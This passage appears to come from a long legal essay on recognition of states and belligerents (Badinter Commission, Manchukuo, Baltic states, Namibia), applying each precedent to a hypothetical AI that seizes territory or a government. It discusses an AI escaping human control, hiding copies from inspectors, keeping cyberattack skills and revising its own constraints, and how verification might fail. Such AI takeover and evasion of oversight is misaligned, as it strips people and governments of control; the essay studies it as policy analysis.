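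A lower court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed in March 1897 in *The Three Friends*. The President had recognised the revolt as a fact, and this was enough for the statute to apply, although there was no war in the legal sense. The rebels were insurgents but not belligerents, and American law could stop people from arming ships for them without giving the rebels any rights at sea.

The judgment also explains why a government might prefer not to recognise belligerency. Moir quotes its list of the consequences, which include a right to blockade and search and the "abandonment of claims for reparation" for citizens' losses in the war. Recognition would have required the United States to let both sides stop its ships, and would have prevented it from asking Spain to compensate Americans for damage in Cuba.

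Insurgency would be a more realistic precedent than belligerency for an AI. If an AI controlled a port or a hospital's computers, a foreign government could make a limited agreement with it, for instance to evacuate that government's citizens or keep patients alive. Under the old rules, the AI would gain only what the agreement gave it.

### Why governments stopped recognising belligerents

The Spanish Civil War of 1936–1939 was clearly a war by the usual tests. The Spanish government announced a blockade of rebel ports in August 1936, and Britain and the United States did not at first dispute its right in principle. But Britain soon denied belligerent rights to both sides. Lord Plymouth, chair of the international Non-Intervention Committee, said the main reason was the presence of foreign volunteers. Chen found this unconvincing, since foreign participation could at most have made the conflict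 an international war, to which the laws of war would apply all the more.

Governments had never had much reason to recognise their own rebels as belligerents. Recognition made a government look weak, encouraged the rebels, and limited the means it could use to suppress them. Third states that recognised rebels risked offending the parent government and exposing their own ships to capture by either side. According to the reference site Crimes of War, governments later refused to recognise groups that rebelled against them. Kalpouzos describes recognition of belligerency as largely in disuse.

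The Islamic State shows how far the practice of recognising belligerents has declined. *Stating the Obvious?*, a master's thesis by Cato, describes an organisation that by 2014 controlled about six million people in Iraq and Syria and had its own courts, taxes, police and identity cards. No government recognised it as a state or even as a belligerent. Its atrocities would have disqualified it under Lauterpacht's third condition, but its administration and territory were more extensive than those of many nineteenth-century rebels.

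Leaving this decision to governments put captured rebels in serious danger, because the laws of war protected them only if a government recognised them as belligerents. In 1949 states therefore agreed on minimum protections that do not depend on recognition. Article 3, which is the same in all four Geneva Conventions, applies to armed conflicts that are not between states. Under it, both sides must treat prisoners, the wounded and civilians humanely, and may not murder, torture or take hostages. Applying the article does not change the legal status of the parties.

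That last provision made the article acceptable to governments that feared giving rebels any standing. *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?*, an opinion paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, confirms that the law applies when hostilities exist in fact, whether or not the parties recognise a war. International courts look for sufficiently intense fighting and a sufficiently organised armed group. But rebels receive less than they did as belligerents, since a government can still prosecute them for taking up arms and third states have no duty of neutrality towards them.

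### Whether recognition still affects the kind of conflict

Recognition may still matter if the rebels claim to have formed a state. In a war between states, captured soldiers are prisoners of war, and their captors cannot prosecute them merely for fighting, as they can in an internal conflict. The ICRC's 2025 commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention maintains that objective criteria determine whether a party is a state, and that the other party's refusal to recognise it is irrelevant.

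In the Lieber Institute's *Statehood in Conflict Classification* (2026), Robert Kolb and Pavle Kilibarda accept the ICRC's answer for Israel and Iran, because both belong to the United Nations, but reject it for breakaway territories such as Somaliland. On Kilibarda's theory, the statehood of such a territory binds only the states that have recognised it. If Somaliland counted as a state in a war with Somalia, they argue, Somali troops there would be occupying territory that Somalia may lawfully regard as its own. Somalia would also have to repatriate prisoners whom it considers its citizens.

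One advantage of the ICRC's approach is that a government cannot reduce its prisoners' protection by refusing to recognise their state. But Kolb and Kilibarda are probably right that few governments would follow that approach when fighting secessionists. They point out that the two sides can agree to apply more of the law of war without settling either side's status, which seems the most practical solution.

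The same disagreement would affect people who fought for an AI-run island. Under the ICRC's approach, they would be prisoners of war if the island was a state. Their status would be less clear if the AI had seized the island unlawfully, since the commentary does not explain whether its "objective criteria" cover how a state arose. Under Kolb and Kilibarda's approach, a parent state that refused to recognise the island could generally treat them as rebels.

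If an AI governed an existing state, its human soldiers would have a stronger claim to prisoner-of-war status. The Third Geneva Convention protects regular forces loyal to a government that their captor does not recognise. Its drafters were thinking of the French troops who fought on under Charles de Gaulle after France surrendered in 1940. Germany did not at first treat these troops as prisoners of war. Kolb and Kilibarda do not object to applying this rule when the state's own status is not in doubt.

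### Could an AI be a belligerent?

If governments revived belligerent status for an AI in open conflict with its home state, countries that hosted its computers and wanted to stay out of the war would have to act as neutrals. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war allows a neutral country to let both sides use its telegraph and telephone cables, but forbids it to let them move troops or munitions across its territory. It must also intern any of their troops who take refuge there. A rented server that only relayed messages would resemble a cable, while a copy of the AI that planned attacks would be more like a soldier.

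By analogy, a neutral host might have to take such a copy of the AI offline until the war ended, but could not hand it over to the enemy. The AI could not use those computers during the war, but the copy would survive. If the AI lacked belligerent status, the host could delete the copy or give it to the home state.

The home state might recognise the AI to free itself from responsibility for what the AI did afterwards. The British lawyer Arnold McNair worried that governments could use recognition of rebels in this way. Chen and Lauterpacht thought this worry misplaced, because a state is not normally responsible for rebels it cannot control. Chen cites a 1920 arbitration, the *Home Missionary Society* case, in which the tribunal stated that a government is not liable for rebels' acts unless it has shown bad faith or been negligent in suppressing the revolt.

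That exception would matter more with an AI than with most human rebels. The victims might argue that the home state had ignored warnings about the system or let its developer train it without adequate safeguards. Chen also cites a Harvard draft code on state responsibility that would have made a government's exemption absolute once it recognised belligerency. Under that rule, a careless government would gain most from declaring its AI an independent enemy. Even if other states accepted the rule, it should not excuse negligence before the AI broke free, and they would have good reason to reject a declaration made to escape responsibility.

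Whether an AI could meet Lauterpacht's conditions depends mainly on whether it holds territory. An AI without territory fails the second condition, and most of what it could do would probably fall short of the first as well. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, was a serious breach of computer security but did not resemble a civil war. An AI with its own territory could meet both conditions if it governed a population and fought over a wide area.

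An AI might organise more easily than human rebels, since its copies could share plans and receive orders almost instantly. But the condition also requires a responsible authority that can control its forces and answer for them. If copies could change their own instructions, or several versions claimed to command the rest, an opponent would not know whose promise to accept in a truce.

The laws of war would be harder to satisfy. An AI might distinguish soldiers from civilians more accurately than frightened recruits do, and it could keep a detailed record of each attack. But it would have to feed and shelter prisoners and care for the wounded, which requires buildings, supplies, and people or robots on site. An AI that fought entirely through rented computers and drones could accept a surrender but might have nowhere to hold the prisoners.

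Today a territorial AI's conflict with its home state could come under Article 3 without recognition, if the fighting was intense enough and the AI's side counted as an organised armed group. The AI's side probably would count if its forces included people. It is less certain whether software and machines alone could be a party to the conflict, since the drafters were thinking of human forces. The article protects persons, so it would cover the AI's human followers and civilians under the AI's rule, but it would not stop the home state from deleting the AI.

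## Yugoslavia's successor states and recognition with conditions

Governments can also attach conditions to recognition. In December 1991 the twelve members of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, published conditions that new states in eastern Europe would have to accept, then asked a panel of judges whether the republics of Yugoslavia had met them. Governments that would rather bargain with an AI than refuse it outright might also set conditions, so it matters how well the European ones worked.

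Yugoslavia was a federation of six republics. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June 1991, and the Yugoslav army fought briefly in Slovenia and for much longer in Croatia. The European Community convened a peace conference under Lord Carrington, a former British foreign secretary, with an arbitration commission of five presidents of national constitutional courts. It became known as the Badinter Commission after its chairman, Robert Badinter of France. Woźnica (2025) explains in *Działalność Komisji Badintera w kontekście uznania państw powstałych po rozpadzie Socjalistycznej Federacyjnej Republiki Jugosławii* that the International Court of Justice could not arbitrate because it hears only disputes between states, and the republics were not yet states.

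### The guidelines of 16 December 1991

If recognition merely acknowledged a fact, the mediators could not use it to influence anyone. Rich (1993), in *Recognition of States*, gives this as the reason why the Community went beyond the traditional criteria. Its foreign ministers adopted guidelines, which three ambassadors passed on to the UN Security Council (Noterdaeme, Merimee and Hannay (1991), in *Letter dated 17 December 1991 from the Representatives of Belgium, France and the United Kingdom*). A new state had to accept five conditions:

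- respect for the UN Charter and two European agreements, above all where they deal with democracy, human rights and the rule of law
- legal protection for minorities and for ethnic or national communities
- respect for all frontiers, which could change only peacefully and by common agreement
- existing commitments on disarmament, nuclear non-proliferation and regional stability
- settlement of regional disputes, and of questions about who inherited the old state's rights and debts, by agreement or, where appropriate, by arbitration.

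The ministers would not recognise entities that resulted from aggression. They also reserved the right to consider "the political realities in each case", which left them free to depart from their conditions.

A second declaration gave the Yugoslav republics one week, until 23 December, to apply. Applicants also had to accept the human rights and minority provisions of a draft convention that Carrington had proposed. The Commission would advise on each application, and the Community would act on 15 January 1992. At Greece's insistence, the ministers added that a republic must have no territorial claims on a neighbouring Community member and must not use a name that implied any. This last condition was aimed at Macedonia, which shared its name with a region of northern Greece.

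Rich calls the procedure "virtually unprecedented". Four republics applied for recognition, but Serbia and Montenegro did not, and both pointed out that the great powers had already recognised them at the Congress of Berlin in 1878.

### The Commission's findings and the governments' decisions

The Commission gave its opinions on 11 January 1992, and the Community followed only two of the four.

| Applicant | The Commission's finding | The Community's decision on 15 January |
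|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | Met the conditions | Recognised |
| Croatia | Minority protections incomplete | Recognised |
| Macedonia | Met the conditions | Not recognised |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Popular will not established without a referendum | Postponed |

Carrington's draft gave minorities considerable autonomy in local government, policing, courts and schools wherever they had "special status". The Commission found that Croatia's constitutional law of December 1991 did not fully include these provisions. President Franjo Tuđman wrote to Badinter accepting them "in principle". In Rich's view, this filled the gap, but Woźnica objects that Tuđman had accepted only the general ideas and not put the detailed rules into effect. Woźnica seems to be right, since Croatia amended the law only on 8 May, almost four months after recognition. The Commission reviewed the amended version in July,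 in its *Observations on Croatian Constitutional Law* (1992), too late to affect Croatia's recognition.

By 23 December Germany had announced, without waiting for any opinion, that it would recognise Slovenia and Croatia, with diplomatic relations to begin on 15 January. It argued that recognition would turn a civil war into an international one and give other countries a legal basis for helping the victims. Britain's foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, had warned that early recognition could destroy the fragile peace in Bosnia and Macedonia.

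The other members now had to follow Germany or split in public. They had just agreed the Maastricht Treaty, which would create the European Union but still had to be signed and ratified. Woźnica argues that they gave way to Germany over Croatia and to Greece over Macedonia to protect the treaty. Craven's more legal explanation, in *The European Community Arbitration Commission on Yugoslavia* (1996), is that the Commission was only finding facts on recognition, and governments treated its opinions as information. Both explanations may be correct. The opinions were never binding, but that does not explain why governments departed from them in exactly the two cases where a member was pressing them to.

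Macedonia had changed its constitution on 6 January to state that it had no territorial claims, and the Commission had found that its name could not imply one, but Greece was not satisfied. In early May the Community offered recognition under a name that all sides could accept, and President Kiro Gligorov complained that such a condition had no precedent. In June the Community asked for a name that did not include the word "Macedonia".

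### Recognition and the war in Bosnia

Bosnia held its referendum within two months. The Serbs, about 31% of the population, boycotted it. According to Rich, turnout was 63.4% and more than 99% of voters chose independence. The Commission had asked for a vote to establish the will of Bosnia's peoples, and one of the three main peoples rejected independence. The Community nevertheless treated the condition as met.

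The Community and the United States recognised Bosnia on 7 April 1992, partly in the hope of preventing a war like Croatia's, which recognition and the arrival of UN peacekeepers seemed to have calmed. Recognition probably deserves little of the credit, because the ceasefire in Croatia dated from 2 January, almost two weeks before the Community recognised the country. In Bosnia the fighting spread in April. In May the Yugoslav army kidnapped President Alija Izetbegović at Sarajevo airport, and he admitted that his republic could not protect its independence without foreign military aid. Bosnia joined the United Nations on 22 May. The war lasted until 1995 and killed about 100,000 people.

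Recognition may not have caused the war, since Bosnian Serb leaders were already preparing to break away. They had proclaimed their own republic on 9 January, two days before the Commission asked for a referendum. Recognition may still have influenced the war's timing, but it clearly did not protect Bosnia, because no government that recognised the country was ready to send troops to defend it.

### A declaratory opinion and a system of rewards

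The Commission had taken a strongly declaratory position in its first opinion, on 29 November 1991. Serbia argued that the other republics were seceding from a Yugoslavia that still existed, while they replied that the whole federation was breaking up. The text, which Pellet, in *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee*, reproduces, reasons as follows:

1. Whether a state exists is a question of fact, and the effects of recognition are purely declaratory.
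2. A federal state exists only if its federal bodies represent its component parts and hold effective power.
3. Four of the six republics had expressed a wish for independence, the federal bodies no longer represented them all, and nobody could enforce a ceasefire.
4. Yugoslavia was therefore in the process of dissolution.

The opinion that Yugoslavia was dissolving helped the republics a great deal, because it meant there was no parent state left whose consent they needed. Woźnica reports the criticism that a "process" of dissolution has no legal content, and that the Commission later accepted that Yugoslavia had still been a legal person in November. The opinion was closer to a prediction than a finding. An AI that took over one region of a functioning country could not rely on it anyway, because the parent state would still exist.

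Seventeen days after the Commission called recognition declaratory, the Community began offering it as a reward for meeting conditions. One can reconcile these positions using Kelsen's distinction between the legal act of establishing that a state exists and the political act of agreeing to have relations with it. A government may attach any conditions it likes to the political act. On this reading, Macedonia was a state throughout 1992, and the Community merely declined to deal with it on equal terms.

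Bosnia is harder to explain in this way. Its government did not control most of the country, and Rich doubts that Bosnia could be described as a state when the UN admitted it. A declaratory theorist might answer that Bosnia had inherited its territory from a dissolved federation and that the standard of effectiveness is lower when no parent state remains. But the Community didn't check effectiveness at all. Rich concludes that the new requirements, meant to supplement the traditional criteria, tended in practice to replace them. He also thinks the events of 1991 and 1992 defeated Lauterpacht's argument that states have a legal duty to recognise.

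In its opinions on frontiers, the Commission held that the old boundaries between republics had become international frontiers, and that the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia had minority rights but no right to redraw those frontiers. An AI that governed an existing province of a collapsing federation might benefit from this rule, but one that had seized a few towns around a data centre would face another obstacle, because it would have no such boundary to inherit.

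### When conditions give leverage

Suppose an applicant values recognition at *V* and would lose *C* by keeping its promises. If the recognising states withhold recognition until the applicant has kept them, it will comply whenever *V* > *C*. Once they have recognised it, the applicant keeps *V* whatever it does, so it has a reason to comply only if *qP* > *C*, where *P* is some other penalty and *q* is the chance that anyone detects a breach and imposes the penalty.

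Article 6 of the Montevideo Convention makes recognition "unconditional and irrevocable". The Convention binds only its American parties, and a new state that breaks a promise it made in return for recognition is usually thought to remain recognised but to be responsible for the breach. European practice had long been similar. The Congress of Berlin made religious equality a condition of recognising Romania. Romania let Jews apply for citizenship individually, and the western powers recognised it in 1880, but most Romanian Jews still lacked citizenship when the First World War began. Governments sometimes withdraw recognition, as eight have from Kosovo, but under the declaratory theory the entity remains a state.

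The Community weakened its position by asking mainly for commitments, which an applicant can give in a letter. Croatia could therefore gain recognition before it had changed its law. In August 1995 a Croatian offensive drove out most of the Serbs in the Krajina region, perhaps 200,000 people. Parliament suspended much of the special-status law the next month, and no Community member withdrew recognition.

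Leverage also depends on the recognising states acting together. If one of them unconditionally offers part of the benefit, worth *V*<sub>s</sub>, the others can bargain only with the rest, and the applicant complies only if *V* − *V*<sub>s</sub> > *C*. Germany's announcement weakened the Community's leverage over Croatia in this way. Acting together also has a drawback, because the Community decided by consensus and Greece could therefore add a condition of its own.

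Governments can keep some leverage by separating recognition from other benefits, such as diplomatic relations or membership of international organisations. On 25 December 1991 the United States recognised all the former Soviet republics but told six of them that diplomatic relations would have to wait until they made commitments on security and democracy. In 2005 the EU delayed membership talks with Croatia for seven months, until the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal in The Hague was satisfied that the country was cooperating.

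Greece used the same means to get Macedonia to change its name. Most countries eventually recognised the republic, many under the name it had chosen, but in 2008 Greece stopped it from joining NATO. The International Court of Justice found that this objection broke a 1995 agreement between the two countries, as Verfassungsblog (2017) recounts. Macedonia still did not join until 2020, after it had become North Macedonia.

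### Conditions for an AI

An AI with its own territory could accept most of the 1991 list. It might promise to respect its neighbours' frontiers and its inhabitants' rights, and it could hold a referendum under international supervision, as the Commission proposed for Bosnia. But other governments would probably worry more about what the AI could do outside the island. They might ask for four further commitments, some much easier for outsiders to check than others.

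**Inspection** would let foreign experts into the data centres, where they could count the chips and meter the electricity to check whether it matched the work the AI had declared. They could also record a cryptographic hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. This would show whether the file they were shown had changed since the last visit, but not whether the same file was running the police or the power grid. They would need chips that report what they are running and that the AI cannot tamper with to check that. Interviews with local staff might be just as valuable, provided the staff could leave the island if they told the inspectors something damaging.

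Limits on copying are much harder to verify. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a stick of chewing gum. Nuclear inspectors can account for plutonium by weight because nobody can duplicate it, but no inspector could certify that an AI had left no hidden copy. A limit on how many copies run at once is more realistic, since each one needs chips and power. If the AI's territory were an island, inspectors could estimate the maximum number from the hardware there. For an AI without territory, cloud companies in every country would have to report what their customers were running, and one uncooperative host could defeat the system.

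Disarmament works for physical weapons, which the AI could destroy in front of witnesses. It does not work well for cyberattacks, because finding flaws to exploit takes the same skill as finding flaws to repair. Outsiders could ask to retrain the model to remove this skill, but agreeing might weaken the AI's claim to independence. A treaty that limited what the AI does and allowed monitoring of its connections to foreign networks would interfere less, but it would give weaker proof that the AI had disarmed.

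Disarmament can come years after a state promises it, as it did in the Soviet successor states. Rich describes how Ukraine and Belarus agreed in December 1991 to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and the Community recognized them within days. The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine only in 1996, after another deal gave it compensation and security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia broke its assurances in 2014. An AI deciding whether to disarm would have good reason to ask what would happen if the other side broke its word.

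**Acceptance of courts** is the easiest undertaking to verify, because the AI would have to make it in public. If other governments accepted the island as a state, it could agree in advance to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. An AI without territory could not appear there but could agree to arbitration. If a court ordered a payment, others could see whether the AI made it, and the AI could deposit money abroad in advance to cover it. If a court ordered the AI to delete its surplus copies, however, it would again be hard to verify that none were hidden.

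It would make sense to demand first whatever the AI can complete before recognition, such as destroying weapons, releasing prisoners or holding a supervised vote. Duties that last for years need a continuing benefit in return. Chips are well suited to this because they wear out, so suppliers could stop deliveries if inspectors lost access. This would work only while the main suppliers agreed, and the AI could try to buy off one of them, much as Croatia benefited from Germany's early decision to recognize it.

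If an AI governed an existing state, other governments would have less to offer it, because they could recognise it only as that state's government. An AI with friendly neighbours might, like the Taliban, make no significant concessions in return for recognition.

### AI agents built to obey treaties

Checking compliance might be easier if the AI could not break the agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out their principals' instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. States would agree on the text, and each would build its agents to comply with it. Possible terms include bans on attacking critical infrastructure, communicating in hidden codes and supporting coups.

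The proposal addresses a familiar problem in arms control, that monitoring strict enough to detect cheating may also reveal military secrets. If a state could show that its agents were incapable of certain actions, its rivals would have less need to watch everything those agents did. Compliance would then depend less on *q*, the chance of detecting each breach. Inspectors would have to establish what kind of agent was running and that nobody had altered it.

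Inspection is difficult because a state could display a treaty-following agent and run another in secret. *Treaty-Following AI* presents its scheme as powerful and verifiable only if it proves technically and legally feasible, and acknowledges that technical constraints remain. Treaties can also be hard to interpret. Tuđman's "in principle" shows how much room an agreed text can leave, and an agent would have to decide for itself whether the treaty banned an action. The paper considers both the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties and special tribunals to settle such questions.

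The scheme is also designed for agents deployed by states, not private ones, and does not treat the AI as a bearer of legal duties. The deploying state makes the promise and answers for the agent's conduct. An autonomous AI asking for recognition would have no state behind it. It would be promising to constrain itself, and if it could revise its own code, as Qu and colleagues' most advanced agents could, it might later remove the constraint. Outsiders could insist that only they be able to change that part of the system, but this would give them the same kind of control over a supposedly independent government as the ability to retrain it.

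The proposal may therefore be most useful before an AI takes power. A country whose ministers delegate much of their work to AI agents could build those agents to refuse to take part in a coup, under a treaty that let other countries check the design. This would not help with a system that had already escaped human control, or one to which ministers had lawfully given power.

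## Manchukuo, the Baltic states and the duty not to recognise

In 1991 the European Community's ministers refused to recognise any entity that resulted from aggression, following an older American policy. The United States had refused to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1932 and the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. Neither refusal ended the occupation, but when the Baltic states regained independence in 1991, they did so as the same legal persons that had lost it, with diplomats already at work and some of their old assets.

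### From the Stimson note to the League's vote

On 18 September 1931 an explosion damaged a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in north-eastern China. Japanese officers had staged it, and their army used it as a pretext to overrun Manchuria. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine*, the U.S. government did not think its interests there justified military action, and few people wanted economic sanctions during the depression. Secretary of State Henry Stimson therefore chose a response that required neither.

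On 7 January 1932 Stimson, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Forbes)*, told Japan that the United States would not accept any situation or agreement that impaired American treaty rights in China, including those concerning China's independence and territorial integrity. In a second clause, he refused to recognise anything brought about in breach of the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty in which Japan, China and many other states had renounced war. That clause became known as the Stimson doctrine. Stimson sent China an identical note, presumably because Japan might force the Chinese government to sign Manchuria away.

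Japan set up the state of Manchukuo in Manchuria on 1 March 1932. Its head was Puyi, the last emperor of China, but the Japanese army controlled it. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly of the League of Nations adopted a report by 42 votes to 1, under which members would not recognise the regime either in law or in fact. Siam abstained and thirteen members were absent, according to a newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Japan left the League even though the report, according to Time's *The League World v Japan*, never explicitly called it an aggressor and recommended recognising its interests in Manchuria.

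On the same day the League of Nations (1933) appointed a committee to help governments keep to a common line, and invited the United States and the Soviet Union, which were not members, to cooperate. The committee's practical recommendations reached members in June, and Britain accepted them (Hansard, 1933). Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, listed seven in an answer that Hansard records:

- Manchukuo could not join general international conventions.
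- It was not a member of the Universal Postal Union.
- Exchange markets should not officially quote its currency.
- Governments might warn their citizens about the risks of taking jobs or concessions there.
- They should not recognise its passports.
- Consuls should avoid anything that implied recognition.
- Shipments of opium and other dangerous drugs needed special care.

None of the seven restricted ordinary trade. The post caused difficulty because mail crossed Manchuria and the Manchukuo authorities expected payment for carrying it. The U.S. State Department learned of a proposal for the League's committee to decide how far post offices could deal with those authorities without implying recognition. The committee made recommendations in May 1934. In a reply sent under Phillips's name, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in Switzerland (Williamson)* (Phillips, 1934), the United States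 promised to follow the recommendations if it had to act to keep the mail moving, but asked the League not to publish the promise without its consent.

### Manchukuo until 1945

Japan recognised Manchukuo in September 1932 and El Salvador did so in March 1934. Italy and Spain followed in late 1937, Germany in 1938 and Hungary in 1939. The Soviet Union promised to respect Manchukuo's territory in a neutrality pact of April 1941. Counts of more than twenty recognising states include puppet governments that Japan or Germany set up. Most of these recognitions reflected alliances with Japan, and they could not make up for Manchukuo's lack of independence.

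Foreign countries traded with Manchukuo without first recognising it. Germany signed a trade agreement with Manchukuo in 1936 while assuring China that this had no political meaning. The Federation of British Industries sent an unofficial mission in 1934, but Manchukuo soon declared a state oil monopoly, which Papers Past's *Trade with Manchukuo* (1934) called an unfortunate difficulty. American sales there rose from about $2.2 million in 1931 to $4.2 million in 1935, and rose again in 1937 and 1938.

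The U.S. State Department's *Press Release Issued by the Department of State on April 6, 1939* (1939) warned against concluding from the later figures that American business had benefited. A large American bank had closed its Mukden branch, and a leading importer of American machinery had closed its offices in Manchuria. Exchange and trade controls discriminated against all foreign businesses except Japanese ones. So Western companies lost business mainly because Japan kept them out, not because their own governments had refused recognition.

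China signed a truce with the Japanese army in May 1933 and later opened postal and rail links with Manchukuo, but it did not give up its title by doing so. In August 1945 the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria despite its 1941 promise, and Manchukuo collapsed within two weeks. The region returned to China, as the Allies had promised at Cairo in 1943.

The State Department's historians call the Stimson doctrine "incredibly ineffectual" against Japanese expansion. This is fair if the aim was to get Japan out of Manchuria, since refusing recognition without restricting trade gave Japan little reason to leave. China also didn't depend on the doctrine for its claim to Manchuria, because it still had a government, an army and, after 1941, powerful allies.

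### The Baltic states from 1940 to 1991

Soviet troops occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940. On 23 July Acting Secretary of State Sumner Welles condemned the takeover in the *Welles Declaration* (1940). President Roosevelt had already frozen the three states' assets in the United States, so the Soviet Union could not collect them. The Soviet Union annexed the three states in August. The Estonian American National Council's *The Triumph of Principle* (2025) says that the occupation reminded some people in Washington of Manchuria, but that the American response was firmer this time.

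The policy lasted until the three states regained their independence, although the United States was allied with the Soviet Union for part of that time. In *Statement by U.S. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton*, issued on the declaration's seventieth anniversary, Clinton (2010) recalled that the Baltic missions in America stayed open throughout the occupation. The US Treasury let them pay their expenses from the frozen money, and they continued to issue passports. Ernst Jaakson, who had joined Estonia's foreign service before the war, was still running its consulate in New York in 1991 and then became the restored state's ambassador.

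Baltic gold held abroad was less secure, even in a country that refused to recognise the Soviet annexation. Sweden accepted the annexation and handed over Baltic gold to the Soviet Union in 1940. Britain never recognised the annexation in law, but in the late 1960s it agreed with Moscow to use Baltic gold at the Bank of England to settle British claims. Both countries compensated the Baltic states after 1991.

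Citizenship survived better. Estonia and Latvia still treated people who had been citizens in 1940, and their descendants, as citizens, because in their view the two states had never ceased to exist. People who had moved there under Soviet rule therefore did not become citizens automatically, and about a third of Estonia's residents had no Estonian citizenship in 1992. Lithuania, which had fewer such settlers, offered citizenship to nearly all its residents.

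The Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement* (2020), issued with the United States, Estonia and Lithuania, credits the Welles Declaration with establishing a framework for the Baltic states' legal survival and eventual restoration. Estonian World's *How the Welles Declaration helped keep Estonia legally alive for 51 Years* (2025) says the declaration helped Estonia reclaim its independence. Both are anniversary tributes, so their claims are worth comparing with the history of Georgia, which had no such policy to rely on. Georgia was independent from 1918 until Soviet troops took it in 1921, and other governments came to accept it as part of the Soviet Union, but it still regained its independence in 1991.

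The Baltic states therefore did not need non-recognition to become independent, but it probably made their return quicker and settled its terms. The United Nations admitted them in September 1991, before the Soviet Union broke up, but did not admit Georgia until July 1992. Georgia's civil war may explain part of this delay. Georgia also returned as a new state, whereas the Baltic states could rely on their pre-war treaties and claim their pre-war property.

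The policy did more for the Baltic states than for China because the Baltic states had lost all their territory and their governments no longer functioned at home. If every other state had accepted the annexation for fifty years, the Soviet Union could have argued that this acceptance had cured the annexation's illegality. On the declaratory theory, the refusals to recognise the annexation prevented that argument but did not by themselves keep the states in existence. On Kelsen's theory, the Baltic states would have continued to exist in relation to the United States but not in relation to Sweden, which had accepted the annexation.

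### When refusal became a duty

Stimson and Welles were making policy, so other governments could choose differently. Australia, for example, recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states in 1974 and reversed the decision the following year. The International Court of Justice (1971) described a duty to refuse recognition in its opinion on Namibia, a former German colony that South Africa had governed under a League of Nations mandate.

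South Africa had imposed apartheid in Namibia. The UN General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate over the territory in 1966, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its continued presence illegal. The International Court of Justice held by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to leave. By 11 votes to 4, it held that UN members had to treat South Africa's acts concerning Namibia as invalid and avoid any dealings that supported its rule. The Court's summary, *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), explains that states could not send consuls to Namibia, make treaties with South Africa on Namibia's behalf, or enter economic relations that might entrench South African authority there.

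The Court made an exception for the inhabitants, who should not lose the benefits of international cooperation because of non-recognition. Other states could therefore still accept registrations of births, deaths and marriages, and some humanitarian treaties continued to apply. Two judges, Petrén and Onyeama, agreed that South Africa's presence was illegal but thought the Court had drawn the consequences too widely. South Africa stayed until Namibia became independent in 1990.

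This exception would be difficult to apply to an AI that ran a territory's hospitals, schools, banks and public records, because almost every document the inhabitants needed would come from it. Other governments could accept a birth certificate or a nursing diploma but reject a contract to sell the territory's minerals. Digital identities would be harder to deal with, because people might need them to open bank accounts abroad, but the AI could also issue them to citizens who don't exist.

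In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, stated the duty in general terms. Under Article 41 of its articles on state responsibility, no state may recognise as lawful, or help to maintain, a situation that results from a serious breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often cite them. *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*, the United Nations' commentary, traces the duty to Stimson's note and cites Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990. No state recognised that annexation, but it was reversed only through war.

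According to the same commentary, the victim state cannot release other states from the duty, even if the conqueror persuades it to recognise the conquest. This rule would be useful against an AI, which might force a country to sign away territory by threatening its power grid.

But Article 41 covers only breaches by a state. It would apply if a government had sent the AI or lent it an army, but might not if the AI had acted alone. Barring a veto, the Security Council could fill this gap by calling for non-recognition, as it did with Southern Rhodesia, whose regime did not represent a state either. Governments could instead argue that the duty protects the inhabitants' right to self-determination, whoever violates it. The Namibia opinion offers some support, because it describes the injured party as a people. This seems the better rule, but it would extend Article 41 beyond its text.

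### Preserving a claim against an AI

If an AI seized part of a country, the displaced claimant would be the parent state, as China was in Manchuria. If it seized a whole government, the state would continue to exist but might have nobody to act for it. Exiled ministers could act for it at first, but their authority would weaken once their terms expired. The Baltic missions were a more durable arrangement, in which career diplomats looked after their states' interests abroad without having to show that they governed anyone. An AI without territory would displace no state, though companies might still claim back money or computers it had stolen.

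Other governments could hold reserves and embassy buildings for the claimant. They could also refuse to recognise the AI's right to own or sell the country's minerals or fishing grounds. Public records might matter even more, because the AI could rewrite the registers of citizens and land. After its removal, people might be unable to prove who had been a citizen or owned a house before the takeover. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state data there, with legal protection similar to an embassy's. To protect against an AI, at least one copy would need to be offline.

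How long such a claim would be worth preserving depends partly on how likely the AI is to lose power. The Baltic states waited 51 years. Over that period, an AI with a 2% chance of losing power each year would have about a 64% chance of losing it, while one with a 0.1% chance each year would have only about a 5% chance. An AI has no ageing leader whose death could start a struggle for succession, but it could run short of chips or fail in a way nobody had expected. Keeping a few diplomats and a set of records costs so little that even a 5% chance might justify it.

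The claim would also become harder to satisfy fairly. When Estonia restored its old citizenry after fifty years, it excluded many people who had spent their lives there. After a century under an AI, few inhabitants might have any connection with the state that had lost power. Their right to choose a government would then be a better reason to end the AI's rule than the old state's title.

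## The People's Republic of China, thirty years without US recognition

Mainland China came under a new government through a civil war, not a foreign occupation like that of the Baltic states. Mao Zedong's Communists proclaimed the People's Republic of China in Beijing on 1 October 1949, and that December Chiang Kai-shek moved his Nationalist government, the Republic of China, to Taiwan. Snow (1959), in *Recognition of the People's Republic of China*, pointed out that more than 98% of the Chinese population lived outside the Nationalists' control. The United States still recognised the Nationalist government as the only government of China until 1979.

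### One state, two governments

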